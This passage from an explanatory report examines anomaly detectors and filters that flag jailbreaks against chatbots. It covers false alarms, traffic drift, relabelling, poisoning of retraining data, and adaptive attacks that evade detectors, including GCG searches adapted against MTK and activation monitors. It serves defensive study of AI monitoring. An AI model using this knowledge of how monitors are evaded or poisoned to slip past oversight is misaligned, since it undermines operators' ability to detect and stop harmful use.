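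When the operator blocks requests, false alarms mainly hurt users. Anthropic's probe-based system refused 0.05% of real traffic. In the example, that rate would refuse about 5,000 conversations, at most 100 of them attacks. A company may accept this for a weapons filter, since refusals take no analyst's time and most users will never see one. It would be much harder to justify if the same few people, such as toxicologists, received most of the refusals.

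For the worst harms, *H* may be so large that the formula favours blocking whole topics, as Fable 5's original biology filter nearly did. A softer response, such as Fable 5's fallback to a less capable model, allows a higher false-positive rate because *C* is smaller.

Far more false alarms are acceptable when an alarm only triggers a stricter check, since each one uses only some extra computing. Anthropic's probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. In the example, that would be 550,000 conversations, of which at most 1 in 5,500 would be an attack. That precision is very low, but the system still saves computing because the larger classifier doesn't have to run on the other 94.5% of traffic.

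The detection rate matters most at this stage, because an attack that the first detector misses never reaches the stricter check. Anomaly detectors look much more practical in this role. At a false-positive rate of 5%, MTK caught 93% of GCG attacks, compared with 19% at the false-positive rate that a service might accept for blocking. The stricter check then has the harder task, because it has to detect attacks that the original filter missed. A check that tests the prompt's effect on a model, as Active Monitoring does, may work better here than a larger filter trained on the same examples.

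If people review the alarms, their time limits how many can be checked. Anthropic's reviewers read about 50 cases a week from the monitoring of its own staff's AI use, according to Mowshowitz. An operator with a fixed number of reviews can rank conversations by suspicion and read from the top instead of setting a threshold, so the useful measure is how many of the first 50 are attacks. Zhang and colleagues' self-assessment suits this arrangement because it gives each conversation a priority for human review.

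Ranking also avoids a sudden flood of alarms when a threshold becomes miscalibrated, but attacks can still rank too low for reviewers to reach.

Another way to limit the work is to check only a random sample of traffic. This reduces real and false alarms in the same proportion, so alarm precision stays the same. Anthropic checked 0.2% of some of its internal traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that all the cybersecurity incidents behind the company's higher estimate of misalignment risk occurred in that portion. In the chatbot example, a 0.2% sample would contain only one-fifth of an attack on average.

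Stored records can be useful even if nobody reviews them at the time. Once someone discovers a new jailbreak, the operator can search past conversations for that technique, as Anthropic searched its transcripts for internet access. Because the search works from a specific description, it should produce far fewer false alarms than a detector that had to flag the technique before anyone knew about it. The search can also show who used the jailbreak and for how long, though it can't undo the harm.

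## Drift in ordinary traffic and attackers who adapt

A detector's false-positive rate holds only for traffic similar to the traffic it was measured on. Chatbot traffic changes whenever the company adds a feature, launches in a new country or lets the model do a new kind of task. The first users of a new feature will send requests that differ from earlier traffic, and an anomaly detector may flag them for that reason alone. False alarms can therefore rise sharply even when the number of attacks stays the same.

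Learned filters also lose accuracy over time, largely because attacks change. Han, Wang and colleagues argue in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (2023) that changes in ordinary activity hurt anomaly detectors more, because they learn only from that activity. A change in attacks doesn't make their training out of date. But when ordinary activity changes, harmless new activity and real attacks both depart from the old pattern, and the detector has no examples of attacks to help it tell them apart.

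### How a 1% false-positive rate becomes 3%

Suppose a company sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of January's harmless conversations. In June it launches an agent that works through files and web pages for the user. Agent tasks soon make up 10% of harmless traffic, and the detector flags 21% of them because they are long and full of code. It still flags 1% of everything else, so the overall rate is

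0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%

With 10 million harmless conversations a month, false alarms rise from 100,000 to 300,000. If the detector catches 80 attacks each month, the share of alarms that are real attacks falls from 0.08% to less than 0.03%. Agent users make up a tenth of the traffic but account for 70% of the false alarms.

The company can recalibrate by raising the threshold until the detector again flags 1% of harmless traffic, but it will then miss more attacks. Suppose that harmless scores and attack scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that the detector catches 80% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. If every harmless score rises by 0.45, the false-positive rate triples to 3%. Raising the threshold by 0.45 brings it back to 1% but cuts the detection rate to 65%. The false-positive rate is more sensitive to drift at stricter thresholds, since the same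 shift would quadruple a rate of 0.1%.

A separate threshold for agent tasks would avoid some of this loss, but the company would need enough harmless examples of the new tasks to set it, and it has none on launch day.

The tests of jailbreak anomaly detectors described so far used fixed collections of prompts, so they don't measure drift. The closest substitute is Zhang and colleagues' test, which replaced ordinary instructions with harmless prompts containing alarming words. Besides the large increases for SelfDefend and HSF, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 12% for the detector GradCuff and from 4% to 9% for GradSafe. Real drift would usually be more gradual but could involve many more kinds of prompt.

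### False alarms on a power grid

Han and colleagues measured drift in a working system at a company that transmits electricity in China. They collected tens of millions of log entries from more than 20 devices over 18 weeks. On each device, an anomaly detector called DeepLog learned the usual order of events and flagged any event it didn't expect next. Analysts then checked the alarms. The table gives the false alarm counts for three devices that the team considered representative.

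| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | Not updated |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The causes were mundane. Device B ran a business platform, and both the number of users and their use of file transfers changed dramatically. Device C received a system update around week 9, and its services started in a different order after the reboot. Operators also sometimes started a service legitimately and forgot to close it.

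The update removed more than 90% of the week-18 false alarms on devices B and C. But the team didn't know which events were real attacks, so the test can't show whether the updated detectors also missed more attacks.

Ordinary traffic can change even more over several years. In a network dataset covering 2006 to 2015, Han's team found two abrupt shifts, in 2011 and 2014. UDP, a basic protocol for sending data, accounted for about 1% of traffic flows until 2010, less than 0.2% from 2011 to 2013, and more than 85% in 2014 and 2015. A detector fitted to the early years would have scored most of the traffic in those last two years as unusual on that measurement.

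### How malware classifiers age

Malware researchers have measured the ageing of learned filters on a much larger scale. For *TESSERACT* (2024), Kan, McFadden and colleagues collected 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They tested a linear classifier, Drebin, and a neural network, DeepDrebin, both of which use the same features, such as the permissions an app requests.

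When the team randomly split data from all the years into training and test sets, the malware classifiers Drebin and DeepDrebin had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84. When they were trained on data from 2014 and tested on the next four years, their scores fell to 0.47 and 0.36. Random splits let a classifier train on malware families that would not yet have appeared when it was deployed.

Most of Drebin's errors were missed attacks. The published counts imply that over the four years it missed about two-thirds of the malware but flagged fewer than 2% of the harmless apps. On the power grid, by contrast, drift caused a large number of false alarms. An operator running a learned filter and an anomaly detector together should therefore expect drift to affect them differently. The filter may miss attacks without anyone noticing, while reviewers will easily see the anomaly detector's false alarms.

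The speed of drift also depends on what is being classified. Kan's team found much less drift in Windows programs, and a classifier for malicious PDF files performed steadily for ten weeks. They suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android, although ten weeks may also be too short for much drift to appear. A general chatbot that gains new features every few months is probably more like Android.

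Kan and colleagues also found that when the harmless apps and the malware in test data date from different years, a classifier can learn to tell them apart by year. The same could happen in jailbreak tests that combine an old collection of harmless prompts with recent attacks.

### Choosing what to relabel

A detector can learn what has changed if people label some of the new data. Kan's team compared several labelling budgets, and each month they chose the apps the classifier was least certain about. The scores are monthly F1 averaged over the four years.

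| Apps labelled each month | Labels over four years | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| All | About 200,000 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps, or about 40 a month, gave almost half the benefit of labelling all of them. A chatbot company would probably get less from the same effort, because attacks make up far less than 10% of its traffic and a small sample might contain none.

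Transcend, a method from 2017, and its successor Transcendent instead check how well each new item fits the known examples of the class that the classifier assigned to it, using p-values like those in Persist-3. They quarantine items that fit poorly until a person can review them. This works best for a classifier with examples of both classes. An anomaly detector would quarantine the items it already flags, so reviewers would still have to check the same alarms.

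Han and colleagues designed their method, OWAD, for detectors that learn only from ordinary data. It has four steps:

1. It converts the detector's raw scores into meaningful probabilities.
2. It runs a statistical test of whether the distribution of those scores has changed.
3. If so, it picks a small set of new items that accounts for most of the change, and a person labels them.
4. It updates the detector on the harmless ones, while limiting changes to the parameters that matter most for older behaviour that is still normal.

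On one power-grid device, OWAD picked out about 200 log entries, and an operator labelled them in half an hour. The researchers also compared OWAD with other methods on logs from a supercomputer, where each method could use labels for at most 30% of the new data.

| Update method | False alarms | Anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 |
| Retraining on old and new data | 2,238 | 233 |
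| Selection by Transcendent | 1,508 | 552 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 |

Transcendent's selection removed more than a third of the false alarms but quadrupled the number of missed anomalies. Counting only false alarms would have made it look almost as good as OWAD. Han's team had to adapt Transcendent to a kind of detector it was not designed for, so the comparison is better evidence of the danger of a careless update than of Transcendent's quality.

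Delay also made drift harder to correct. In the supercomputer test, an early update with OWAD gave an F1 score of about 0.65 two periods later. Waiting one more period before updating left the score for that same period below 0.45.

### When an update absorbs an attack

Human labels are expensive, and a company that has promised not to read its customers' conversations may be unable to get them. The detector still has to relearn what is normal or it becomes outdated. If it relearns automatically from all recent traffic, that traffic will contain attacks, and the detector can come to accept them as normal. Axelsson, and later Sommer and Paxson, described this risk in intrusion detection.

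Rimmer and colleagues report a consensus that traffic from a live network is never free of attacks unless someone cleans it. Some attacks, such as automated scans for weak points, are so common that they are part of the background. Cleaning the data with a signature detector or learned filter removes only the attacks that tool recognises and leaves the ones the anomaly detector is supposed to catch.

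Contamination can let jailbreaks through even if the detector's model of normal traffic hardly changes. Suppose a company resets its threshold each month at the 99th percentile of 10,000 recent prompts, and 150 of those prompts are copies of a popular new jailbreak that all score higher than any harmless prompt. Only the top 100 scores lie above the threshold, so 50 of the copies fall below it. About a third of later copies will then pass, even though they also score higher than any harmless prompt.

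With a threshold at the 99.9th percentile, only 15 copies are enough for the same effect. Such contamination would be rare at the base rates in the chatbot example. It becomes a concern when a jailbreak spreads quickly or an attacker sends material to influence the training. Rimmer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kloft and Laskov in which such "poisoning" worked against a simple anomaly detector on data from real web traffic.

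Several recent methods try to relearn safely without human labels. *When Normality Shifts* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one for data in tables. Its detector learns from new items it confidently considers normal, avoids learning the patterns of those it confidently considers anomalous, and ignores the rest. Across 15 datasets, it had the best overall results of the methods tested.

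However, Huang's team created the shifts artificially, and the method depends on the old detector recognising some of the new normal data. That is plausible when ordinary traffic changes gradually. After an abrupt change like the one on device C, the detector might confidently classify the new normal activity as anomalous, and the update would reinforce the mistake. Piet's self-labelling filter has a similar weakness when attacks change abruptly.

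*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) also replaces human labels with automatic ones. Its detector starts with labelled examples of both normal traffic and attacks, then gives each new item the label whose typical scores fit it better. The paper reports F1 scores up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's on three network datasets.

This is encouraging, since OWAD used human labels. But Mousavipour's detector learned from known attacks, which makes it partly a learned filter, and a new attack that resembles normal traffic would still get the wrong label. One of the datasets, CICIDS2017, covers only five days, and Rimmer and colleagues cite research that found flaws in it.

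Yang and colleagues' AdaptiveGuard could make the opposite error. If the toll-road company launched a new payment option, the detector might wrongly flag customers' questions about it as unusual, and after the next update the system would refuse such questions.

### Harmful requests with ordinary measurements

A detector doesn't score a request directly. It takes some measurements of the request, φ(*x*), and computes the score from those:

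*s*(*x*) = *g*(φ(*x*))

If a harmful request and an ordinary one have the same values on everything an anomaly detector measures, they get the same score, so no threshold can flag the harmful request without also flagging the ordinary one.

Many attacks look ordinary even when the attacker makes no effort to evade detection. Human-written jailbreaks, for instance, have ordinary perplexity. In network security, Rimmer and colleagues cite a study that found attacks are more unusual than normal traffic on average, but the two overlap heavily. Adding measurements helps only if a harmful request can't easily look ordinary on all of them at once.

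An attacker who knows of the detector can aim for this overlap. Intrusion detection researchers call this a mimicry attack and studied it well before language models became widespread. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues reported in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attackers could also evade monitors that read a language model's activations, including anomaly detectors.

### Tests against adaptive attackers

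Zhang and colleagues tested MTK and four other detectors against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the detector. They adapted GCG, the automated search, to evade the detector while making the model comply. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of harmless prompts. The table gives the results on Llama 2.

| Detector | Standard GCG attacks caught | Adapted attacks caught | Adapted attacks that succeeded and escaped |
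|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% |

On another model, Vicuna, the first four detectors caught none of the adapted attacks, while MTK caught 85%. Three of those four had caught more than 70% of standard attacks on Llama 2, so a detector's success against standard attacks is a poor guide to how it will do against adapted ones.

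Those four detectors are not anomaly detectors in the sense used here. HSF, for example, is a classifier trained on labelled prompts. Zhang's team places Learning to Detect in the same family as MTK and lists it as not robust to adaptive attacks, but it was not among the four they attacked. The comparison therefore includes only one anomaly detector, MTK. It resisted the attacks, but Bailey and colleagues evaded other anomaly detectors that read activations.

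This resistance is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. MTK's score depends on ranks, which change in jumps, so the search program had to optimise against approximations of the score. For the other four, the program could work directly on the underlying measurements. MTK's advantage may therefore come partly from facing a weaker attack, and an attack with a better approximation could do more damage.

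The team tried three approximations at nine settings each, and the share of attacks that both succeeded and escaped detection never exceeded 19%. The team calculated this share by multiplying the success rate by the miss rate, which assumes that the attacks MTK misses succeed as often as the ones it catches. If the missed attacks succeed more often, the true share is higher.

All the attacks were also versions of GCG, aimed at two small open models. No human red-teamers tried to get past MTK, whereas red-teamers have sent hundreds of thousands of queries against Anthropic's learned filters. The threshold was also loose. At a stricter one, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, MTK misses four in five GCG attacks that don't try to evade it, so an attacker would have little need to adapt.

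Most of the other detectors have even less evidence behind them. Among those that score a prompt's text, only Jain and colleagues' perplexity filters faced an adaptive attack. The results given earlier for Learning to Detect, ALERT and Persist-3 also come from attacks that nobody had adapted to those detectors. (One attack in ALERT's test is called Adaptive Attack, but it adapts to the target model, not to the detector.)

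### What evasion costs an attacker

A detector that attackers can evade may still be useful if evasion makes attacks less reliable, takes more work or exposes the attacker. Researchers have measured the loss of reliability to some extent, but they have hardly measured the added work or the exposure.

In Zhang's tests, the success rate fell as the search put more weight on escaping MTK, but the size of the drop varied widely with the approximation of MTK's score. Under one approximation, the rate fell from 75% to 30% and then to almost nothing. Under another, it fell from 62% to 21%. Under the approximation that best matched MTK's score, it fell only from 72% to 57%. The tests included no setting with zero weight on evasion, so they don't show how much the success rate drops when a standard attack is first changed to evade MTK.

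Evading the other four detectors seems to have left many of the attacks effective, since between 57% and 92% of the adapted attacks still succeeded. Two earlier results support the idea that evasion makes attacks less useful, though. Jain's adaptive attacks became less effective as they put more weight on low perplexity, and the disguises that Cunningham's team studied made the model's answers less accurate.

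The extra work that evasion takes is harder to estimate. Zhang's team ran 1,000 rounds of search at each setting, but a fixed number of rounds can't show how many more an attacker needs because of the detector. Any extra work per attacker also shrinks if one person does it and others copy the result.

The third difficulty depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose each attempt against MTK has a 17% chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 76% chance of triggering an alarm, and that attempts are independent. The attacker will need about six attempts on average to succeed unnoticed, and on average more than four of them will trigger alarms. An operator who counts alarms per account would have a good chance of noticing.

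An attacker who has copies of the model and the detector, as in Zhang's test, can fail in private and send only the attempt that works. This is realistic when the model is open and the detector is published. If a company keeps both secret, the attacker must either probe the live service or practise on a substitute and hope the result carries over. Rimmer and colleagues say it is unknown how practical such attacks are against real network detectors. None of the jailbreak studies discussed here measures how many visible attempts an outsider would need to get past an anomaly detector on a commercial chatbot.

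Attackers have to give something up to avoid an anomaly detector only if their attack would otherwise look unusual. An attack that relies on a false claim of authorisation already looks ordinary, so the attacker gives up nothing.
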